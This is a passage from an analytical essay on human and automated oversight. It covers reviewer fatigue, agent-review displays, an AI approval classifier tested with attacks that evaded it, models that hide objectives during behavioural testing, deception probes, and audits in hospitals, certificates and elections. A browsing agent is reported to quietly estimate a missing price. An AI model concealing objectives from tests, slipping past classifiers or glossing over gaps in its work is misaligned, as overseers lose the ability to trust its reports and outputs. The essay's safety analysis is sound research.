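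The formula shows where the harm comes from. Suppose that a share *d* of the actions in a long queue are dangerous. Adding one more action near the front pushes every later action back a place. Over the 40 reviews in which the reviewer is tiring, each loses two percentage points of reliability, so the reviewer can expect to catch

40 × 0.02 × *d* = 0.8*d*

fewer dangerous actions further back. The addition is worthwhile only if its own chance of being dangerous is higher than that. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, an action with a one-in-ten-thousand chance costs more attention than it is worth.

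Turan is clear that this is a simulation and that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. Anthropic's experiment offers some support for that assumption, since its testers caught less as they saw more prompts. But Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, while the testers caught about 17%. If 17% is typical of a fresh reviewer and 5% of a tired one, sending fewer prompts could at best raise the catch rate from 5% to 17%, which would be a real gain but would still leave a poor safeguard.

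Choosing which actions to send also assumes that somebody knows which ones are dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions as each. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. This shows that a model's answers change with the attitude to risk it is given, but it doesn't show how far human reviewers would disagree.

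### Better displays for reviewers

Reviewers might do better if they could see more clearly what the agent has done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

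The first study used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had failed to find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. People found the list of steps too long and repetitive to check.

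The second study replaced this record with shorter summaries. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. It showed a sensible sequence of steps but not the mistake inside one of them.

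The third study compared the original display with a new one built around the checklist, with each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 with the new one. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the published averages imply that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

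When reviewers found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. When they missed one, their average confidence that the answer was right was higher with the new display, rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks contributed. The ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist marked it as met too, and the reviewer could repeat the agent's mistake.

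A classifier can be easier to improve than a human reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the code it was protecting. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. These attacks were artificial, so the gain on real commands may differ.

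### Drug alerts and barcode checks

Hospitals have dealt with overrides for much longer than software developers have. Prescribing software warns doctors when a new drug may interact with another, the dose looks too high, or the patient has a recorded allergy. Doctors can usually override a warning by giving a reason. Many warnings are irrelevant to the patient, and doctors override a large share of them.

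An override is justified when the doctor knows something that makes the alert irrelevant. A patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble, or the recorded "allergy" may have been an upset stomach. An override is harmful when the alert was right and the doctor dismissed it along with the other alerts.

The override rate does not show whether doctors are dismissing false alarms or alerts that matter. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 alerts, 50 of which matter, and each overrides 900. The first overrides only false alarms. The second overrides 45 of the 50 that matter, as would be expected from overriding at random. Both have an override rate of 90%, but only the second is putting patients at risk. To tell them apart, someone has to review the patients' records and judge each override.

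Even a doctor who is usually right can do harm on balance. Let *a* be the share of overrides that are correct, *B* the benefit of correctly dismissing a false alarm, and *L* the loss from dismissing a real one. Compared with obeying every alert, overriding helps only if

*a* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If ignoring a real warning does 50 times as much harm as obeying a false one, a doctor's overrides reduce harm only if more than 98% of them are right. A doctor whose overrides are right 95% of the time would do better to obey every alert. The hospital would do better still to remove the alerts that are nearly always wrong, so that the doctor has a reason to read the rest.

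Before giving a medicine, a nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the package, and the system checks that they match the prescription. If the wristband is smudged or the patient is asleep on it, the nurse may scan a spare copy kept somewhere more convenient. This can be right when the patient urgently needs the drug and the nurse is certain of the patient's identity. It becomes dangerous as a habit, because the copy will match the prescription even if the wrong patient is in the bed.

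An override usually leaves a record that someone overruled the tool, but a workaround like this one is logged as a successful check. A hospital that compares only its logs could therefore conclude that doctors ignore their safety tool while nurses comply with theirs, even if the nurses' workarounds are more dangerous than the doctors' overrides. To find workarounds, managers have to watch people work or look for signs such as several patients' wristbands scanned within seconds at the same spot. They also need to ask why people use the workarounds, because discipline will not fix a cause such as a scanner battery that keeps dying.

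### When oversight excuses a flawed tool

Governments often require a human to oversee automated decisions. Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world and found three approaches. Some documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. Judges in several parts of the United States did override their software, but often to detain people it had recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of a tool's advice don't reliably help, and in some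 studies they made people trust wrong advice more.

Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court praised such tools for their accuracy but required a written warning about their possible errors and biases. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the program. Green points out that if judges may use a prediction only when it makes no difference, they have no reason to use it at all.

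Oversight also shifts blame from the agency's leaders, who choose the tool, to the official who accepts or rejects its advice. Chiodo and colleagues call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a faulty system as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and so helps to keep the system in use.

The first objection has more evidence than the second. Green shows that policies rely on oversight that seldom works, but he supports the claim about legitimacy only with argument and examples. He does not compare agencies that had such a policy with agencies that lacked one, so it is hard to know how many would have rejected a bad tool without a promise of supervision. His remedy still makes sense without that comparison. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification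 for public review and approval. The agency would have to improve or abandon any tool too inaccurate to use without frequent overrides.

Green does not want to remove people and leave the algorithm in charge, and there are good reasons not to. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. People also know facts that are missing from a tool's data, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example. And some errors are so widespread that only somebody with authority over the whole system can correct them. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

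An override is most likely to help when the person has relevant information that the tool lacks, enough time to use it, and real authority to act. A child-welfare worker who has spoken to the family may meet all three conditions. A developer answering the sixtieth approval prompt of the afternoon probably doesn't, and a block that the developer cannot lift alone is better protection. For cases in between, the EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself.

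To find out which situation it is in, an organisation needs to know how often its overrides are right. Some overrides make this hard to check. When a judge detains a defendant whom the software had recommended for release, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

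## Judgements that cannot be checked against outcomes

Decisions other than detention may also be impossible to check against outcomes. Some harms are too rare to learn from, some appear too late, and people sometimes disagree about what counts as harm. More data or a better test can help with some of these problems but not all.

### Why outcomes may not settle a judgement

A blocked action has no outcome to observe. If a loan officer approves 80 of 100 applicants and four of those 80 default, 95% of the approvals were right. But the 20 refusals could all have been mistakes, and the bank's records would look the same. The bank can find out by lending to a few people it would normally refuse and accepting the losses. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment on a live customer database with commands that might wipe it, but running them on a copy is sometimes a good substitute.

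Rare harms leave too few cases to learn from. An airliner system that just meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours has about one chance in ten of failing anywhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). A system with ten times the failure rate would still have a 37% chance of no failures in that time, so even a perfect record would not be clear evidence of which system was in use.

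Some harms appear long after the decision that caused them. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually develops decades after exposure. An engineer who approved asbestos insulation for a factory in 1960 would have seen healthy workers for years, and could have approved it for a hundred other buildings before the first diagnosis.

People can also agree on the facts and still disagree about how serious the harm is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, ask how to compare mild distress among large numbers of chatbot users with injuries from a chemical plant under AI control. They report a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are a hundred times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. A regulator with perfect accident records could therefore find the same car safe enough or far too dangerous, depending on the standard it chose.

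### When experience produces skill

Where outcomes are missing, organisations often rely on experienced people. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions served them well. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes how the two expected to disagree about when to trust an expert but found that they mostly agreed. Experience produces reliable intuition only if cues that a person could notice have a stable relationship with what happens next, and the person has had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

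Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some recognised dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified a set of cues by asking them about particular cases, and a few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Long-term political forecasting fails the test of regularity. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, so more practice would not help.

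Feedback can also be quick but misleading. An early twentieth-century physician often felt that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. Each new case would have strengthened his trust in his intuition. An approver who blocks everything unfamiliar has a milder version of this problem, because the absence of accidents seems to confirm every block.

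When a judgement cannot be checked against outcomes, confidence in it is a poor guide to its accuracy. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how they would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, so several weak, repetitive clues can make someone very sure.

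Skill in one part of a job doesn't guarantee skill in another. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A developer soon learns which commands break a program, because the error appears within seconds, but may never learn which deletions make a colleague lose a day's work. The developer may still feel equally sure about both judgements.

A formula that replaces the expert also needs outcomes. Kahneman and Klein say that building one requires a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change.

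### How much testing a rare failure needs

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of *n* trials would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that it is.

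| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free running needed | Time with one copy running |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 3.4 years |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce the last figure to 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an even stricter limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

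Engineers can measure how quickly a program improves as they fix its faults and project the trend forward, but this may not save enough time to make testing practical. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their limit after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

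Common faults tend to show up early, which leaves the rare ones until last. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system where nearly twelve times as much testing made failures less than four times as rare. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period without failures after each repair.

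Faster computers now make very large simulated tests possible. But as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up to their earlier paper, these tests leave room for doubt about the simulation and about the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer is right. If the oracle contains the same mistake as the program, a billion simulated hours will not reveal it.

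An approval gate's miss rate can be measured only on harmful commands. To show that a classifier misses fewer than one in a thousand of them, testers need about 3,000 harmful commands without a miss. If one command in a thousand is harmful, someone has to recognise all 3,000 among about three million commands.

### Combining evidence in an assurance case

Engineers can combine testing with other evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case for a railway signalling program might include test results, a mathematical proof about part of the code, an analysis of what could go wrong, and the service record of an earlier version. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the UK nuclear industry adopted the original form, the safety case, in 1965 after a fire at the Windscale reactor.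 The offshore oil and railway industries later adopted safety cases after disasters of their own.

A program with no faults never fails, so a proof that a program is correct can support claims about failures too rare to test for. But the proof may rest on a wrong assumption, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They conclude that combining such evidence with testing supports stronger claims than testing alone, but often still falls several orders of magnitude short. They reject any single numerical limit for all software, because a short program in a nuclear protection system is much easier to analyse than a national air traffic control network.

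The gain also depends on how independent the lines of evidence are. If the tests and the analysis both rely on a list of hazards that omits a serious one, both can be misleading, just as the faulty list of test servers led to errors by both the developer and the tool.

In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The design had contained this danger for decades, and the safety case that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence produced between 2001 and 2005 should have identified it. But BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without properly checking it.

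Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The 3/*n* bound shows how little such a record can prove. For example, if a fleet flies 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire, that record still cannot rule out a rate of one such fire in every 100,000 hours.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", a name meant to remind the people who write them to look for danger instead of arguing it away. Habli and colleagues similarly argue that safety cases turn into paperwork when people lack the right attitude. That may well be true of the Nimrod, but it is difficult to test in general, because an organisation with the wrong attitude may sincerely believe it has the right one. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence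 that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Accepting an assurance case is also a judgement, and it may not be possible to check it against outcomes for many years.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped develop safety cases, regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. They want the people who write a case to include each serious doubt as a separate claim, then refute it or accept it as a remaining risk. Others can write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. An argument passes only if the reviewers cannot think of any new information that would change their minds. The Nimrod's safety case would probably have failed this demanding standard, but the standard depends on what the reviewers can imagine, so a danger that nobody had thought of would not affect the result.

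Assurance is harder for large AI models because engineers struggle to understand how the models work and often don't know where customers will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers therefore fall back on methods that give very low confidence, such as random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

### What behavioural tests cannot rule out

Some AI systems might behave differently when nobody is testing them. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective throughout testing produces the same results as one that has no such objective.

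Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden objective. If all of these models pass every test, as harmless models do, then one in 100 of the models that pass still has a hidden objective, and ten thousand more tests that they all pass won't change that share. The 3/*n* bound doesn't help, because it assumes that the trials fairly represent the conditions of use. If instead half of the models with hidden objectives fail at least one test, the share among those that pass every test falls to about one in 200.

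The argument is therefore strongest when a model conceals its objective perfectly. Seth and Sankarapu apply it to claims that a model lacks some dangerous property, where a mistake could have very serious consequences. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, and that such tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model shows a specified demographic bias.

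Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. A linear probe, for example, looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates honest responses from deceptive ones. In one study they cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one response in a thousand were deceptive, more than nine in ten flagged responses would be honest. The researchers could calculate the probes' error rates only because they already knew which responses were deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap, and outside auditors rarely have the access to run them.

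### Planting cases with known answers

When real cases reveal too little, an organisation can plant artificial ones, as Anthropic did with the dangerous commands it showed to testers. Airports routinely do this through threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. After the screener flags or passes the bag, a message identifies the threat as artificial or reports the miss, and the system records the result.

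These messages give screeners the quick, unambiguous feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, for a danger that most screeners will never actually face. They also produce enough data to measure a screener's performance. If a screener finds 90 of 100 planted threats, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 83% to 94%.

Airports can use the results to find out when screeners struggle. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez examined four months of projection data from baggage screeners. Detection got worse over longer shifts with many bags a minute, and the decline began within the first ten minutes. A manager could rotate screeners sooner at busy times, then check whether they found more of the planted threats.

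The projected images test only whether screeners spot threats on the monitor. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests were also seeded, but they covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches. A checkpoint could therefore do well on projected images but miss items hidden under clothing.

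A good result shows that the screener can recognise threats like those in the image library. If screeners learn to spot the artificial images by some visual oddity, the measured rate will be too high. The library will also lack any kind of bomb its designers have never thought of, however many tests the airport runs. Seeded tests check how well people apply a rule, not whether the rule is a good one, so finding every planted pair of scissors does not show that banning scissors makes flying safer.

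### Comparing reviewers with one another

When nobody knows the right answers, an organisation cannot test reviewers by planting cases with known answers, but it can give two reviewers the same cases. If each case has one right answer out of two, one reviewer is wrong whenever they disagree. Two reviewers who disagree on 10% of cases therefore have an average error rate of at least 5%. Their average could be much higher, because reviewers who make the same mistake agree.

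High agreement can also be less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two reviewers, allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two people each approve 97% of prompts at random, they will agree on 94.2% of them. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

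Agreement among reviewers is useful evidence that they understand a policy in the same way, but it doesn't show that the policy is right. Researchers in Klein's field often identify experts by asking people who work with them, but Kahneman and Klein add that this consensus must reflect some objective measure of success, such as how far a fire spread before the crew controlled it. Without such a check, reviewers may agree closely only because they had the same training.

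Low agreement also needs interpretation. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a command will delete customer data, which they can settle by examining the command. Or they may agree that it will, but disagree about whether the customer should mind. Kappa is the same in both cases, so someone has to ask the reviewers for their reasons.

### Giving a monitor a reason to look

A reviewer who watches for a very rare fault can report "no fault" without looking and nearly always be right. A second reviewer checking the first might do the same, and so might a third. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman showed how a manager can avoid adding reviewers endlessly by sometimes having a fault introduced deliberately.

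A simplified version of his scheme has a manager, a developer and a reviewer:

1. Before each job, the manager privately tells the developer either to do it properly or to leave in a fault. Suppose that the manager asks for a fault in 5% of jobs, chosen at random.
2. The reviewer doesn't know which instruction the developer received. Inspecting the work takes effort, and only the reviewer sees the result.
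3. The reviewer reports either "sound" or "faulty", and the manager compares the report with the secret instruction.
4. If they match, the reviewer earns 1/0.95 units, or about 1.05, for "sound" and 1/0.05 units, or 20, for "faulty". If they don't match, the reviewer earns nothing.

A reviewer who inspects every job earns an average of

0.95 × (1/0.95) + 0.05 × (1/0.05) = 2 units per job.

A reviewer who always reports "sound" or always reports "faulty" without inspecting earns only 1 unit on average. Inspecting therefore earns an extra unit, and the manager can raise all the payments until that extra is worth more than the effort. The manager can also make the developer's pay depend on a match, to give the developer a reason to follow instructions.

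The scheme still works if the developer occasionally makes a genuine mistake. Most of the faults the reviewer finds will be deliberate, so reporting "faulty" remains the reviewer's best choice. When the fault is a genuine mistake, the report will conflict with the manager's instruction, and the manager will know to take a closer look.

Deliberate faults create extra work because someone must make sure they do no harm and remove them afterwards. The manager can use fewer of them, but must then offer a larger reward for finding each one. At one fault in 1,000 jobs, the reward rises from 20 units to 1,000. With no deliberate faults at all, the reviewer would again have no reason to look. The scheme also fails if the developer tells the reviewer about the secret instruction, because the reviewer can then earn full pay without inspecting anything.

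Rahman's result can make careful checking worthwhile without hiring someone to watch the reviewer. But the manager decides what counts as a fault, and the reviewer earns money by agreeing with that decision. If the manager wrongly believes that a certain kind of command is safe, a reviewer who correctly reports it as faulty will lose money.

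## Recording and auditing decisions instead of blocking them

An organisation can limit the damage from a bad decision without blocking it, by keeping a log or paper trail of what people do and having somebody else examine it later. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for measures that prevent failures and "oversight" for those that detect and repair them afterwards or give people a reason to avoid them next time. An auditor starts from what happened, so nobody has to foresee every dangerous action, but the harm has already begun by the time of the audit.

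### The losses under a gate and under an audit

Suppose that people in an organisation would make *N* harmful decisions in a year, and that each costs *H*. A gate that stops a share *p* of them leaves a loss of

*N* × *H* × (1 − *p*),

plus the cost of false blocks. Under an audit, some people behave better because they expect a review, which prevents a share *e* of the harmful decisions. The auditor detects a share *d* of the rest, and the organisation recovers a share *r* of the harm from each one detected. The remaining loss is

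*N* × (1 − *e*) × *H* × (1 − *d* × *r*).

If ten harmful decisions would each cause a loss of 1, a gate that stops 60% of them leaves a loss of 4. An audit that deters 20% of them, detects 90% of the rest and recovers 80% of the loss from those it detects leaves a loss of 2.24. The audit also avoids false blocks, but it requires paying auditors.

The result depends heavily on *r*. With the other values unchanged, the audit does better than the gate only if the organisation can recover more than about 56% of the harm it detects. If it can recover nothing, the audit leaves a loss of 8, twice the gate's loss. Detection is then useful only as a deterrent, and the audit would have to deter 60% of harmful decisions to match the gate.

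An average can hide this problem. Suppose nine of the ten decisions are as recoverable as before, but the tenth causes a loss of 100 that nobody can undo. Gating all ten now leaves a loss of 43.6, and auditing all ten leaves 82. Auditing the nine ordinary decisions and gating only the tenth leaves 42, and people making ordinary decisions no longer have to wait for approval. So the organisation should sort decisions by whether it can reverse them before it chooses between the two methods.

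Recovery also gets harder with time. If a server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, an audit every three months will usually come too late to restore them. If an agent sends customers' data to a stranger, even an audit within the hour may be too late.

The other two values also need care. The prospect of an audit deters people who have something to lose, but it won't prevent an honest mistake. *d* depends on whether the auditor can recognise a harmful decision, which may not be possible when the judgement can't be verified.

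### A public log of web certificates

When someone visits a website over a secure connection, the browser uses a certificate to confirm that the site is genuine. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browsers traditionally accepted one from any authority they trusted. An authority that made a mistake or lost control of its systems could therefore let an impostor pose as any site.

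This happened to the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011. Attackers broke in and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the Google one and did not tell the public. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the breach, and *Black Tulip* (2012), its report, describes how someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The attack came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites could use. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

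Engineers at Google responded with a system that Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) set out in *Certificate Transparency*. It doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but it makes it very hard to use one without leaving public evidence:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the entry, usually within a day.
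2. The browser checks that the certificate comes with these promises. Chrome has required them for all newly issued certificates since 2018.
3. Website owners, or monitoring services that work for them, search the logs for certificates in their names that they never requested.
4. Other parties check that the log's operator has not removed or altered old entries.

The last check relies on a Merkle tree. A computer calculates a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, represents the whole log. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator needs to supply only about 30 fingerprints, because the tree is about 30 levels high. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so somebody has to compare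 the roots those people receive. Chrome reduces this risk by requiring promises from logs run by different operators.

In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued a certificate for Google's domains without Google's permission. Symantec reviewed its records and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google's staff searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for registered domains and 2,458 for unregistered ones. Outside researchers later found further problems, and in 2018 Chrome stopped trusting the certificates that Symantec's old system had issued.

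Google could check Symantec's account for itself. A website's owner knows which certificates they requested, so an auditor can find out whether each one was authorized. Few people who examine an AI agent's log have a comparable way to tell whether each decision was right.

### Checking an election without trusting the software

Voting machines pose a similar problem, since election officials can't prove that the software has no faults. Ronald Rivest (2008), a cryptographer, proposed a way to address this in *On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems*. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in an election's outcome. A scanner that counts paper ballots can meet this standard because people can count the ballots by hand, but a machine that stores votes only in its memory can't.

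A full hand count is slow, so officials in some places use a risk-limiting audit. They examine a random sample of paper ballots and keep adding ballots until the sample strongly supports the reported result. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine's result. The risk limit, α, is the greatest chance that the audit will confirm a winner who lost.

Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) give a simple stopping rule in *BRAVO*. Suppose a machine reports that Ada beat Ben with 60% of the vote, and the risk limit is 10%. The auditors start at 1 and draw ballots, multiplying their running total by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) for each ballot for Ada and by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) for each ballot for Ben. They confirm the result when the total reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 10 in this case.

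| Ballots drawn | For Ada | For Ben | Running number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 37 | 23 | 5.0 |
| 119 | 71 | 48 | 9.3 |
| 120 | 72 | 48 | 11.2 |

In this example the auditors stop at the 120th ballot. The rule limits the risk because, if Ada had only tied, each ballot would be equally likely to multiply the number by 1.2 or by 0.8, so on average it would stay the same. The number would behave like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt. That gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten units. If Ada had lost, the chance would be even lower.

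The audit needs about 120 ballots on average when the winner actually has 60% of the vote, whether the electorate is 100,000 or ten million. If the winner has only 51%, it needs about 11,600. The audit therefore checks more ballots in close elections, where a small error could change the winner.

The auditors don't need to know anything about the software, but they need paper that shows what voters wanted. Some machines print the ballot for the voter, who is supposed to check it. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) describes a mock polling station where the machines changed one choice on each printout. Without any prompting, 40% of participants looked at the printout and only 6.6% told a poll worker about an error. A perfect hand count of those ballots would confirm the altered votes. Officials can reduce the problem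 by letting most people mark their ballots by hand.

### Logs that nobody reads

A public log is useful only if somebody looks at it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for a well-known public service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The certificates appeared in public logs, and Cloudflare sells a service that monitors those logs, but it learned of them only in September 2025, from other people. Cloudflare (2025) explained in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* that its system did not send alerts for this type of certificate, and that it had not switched on alerts for all its domains because it had too many. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, which most major browsers did not trust.

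This is similar to approval fatigue, except that the tired reader is now an auditor. A random sample of ballots can confirm an election because the auditors want to know one overall result, but sampling is less useful for finding individual harmful commands. If a log contains 100,000 commands of which 100 are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will include one harmful command on average, and more than a third of such samples will include none. In the loss model, reducing the share detected, *d*, from 90% to this 1% raises the loss from 2.24 to 7.94, even if people remain as wary of the audit as before.

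An auditor can do better by choosing which log entries to read, such as every deletion on a live server. Software can make the first selection, but the audit then depends on the rules or model it uses, and any entry the software misses will probably go unread.

Reading the log may not be enough either. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened.

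### Who pays the auditor

An auditor may also see a problem and not report it. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Until 2009, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a system in which they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

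Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which careless measurement would not easily explain. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

By the end of the trial, plants in the new system also had emissions about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. A separate survey team measured the emissions, so this result does not depend on the auditors' honesty.

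Even if every violation that auditors reported under the old system was real, they reported only about 12% of the violations. Replacing the 90% in the loss model with 12% raises the loss from 2.24 to about 7.2. The auditors had the same training and similar instruments in both systems, but the new one gave them more reason to tell the truth. A regulator can therefore improve human judgement considerably without finding better people.

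The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy. The repeat measurements also required a quantity that a second person could measure. Checking a chimney this way is much easier than checking whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate.

### Accountability for the process

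Auditing could also improve decisions by making people think harder before they act. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of psychological research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that people tended to think more carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. If they knew the audience's views, they often shifted their own towards them. If they had already decided by the time they learned they would have to explain themselves, they tended to defend what they had done.

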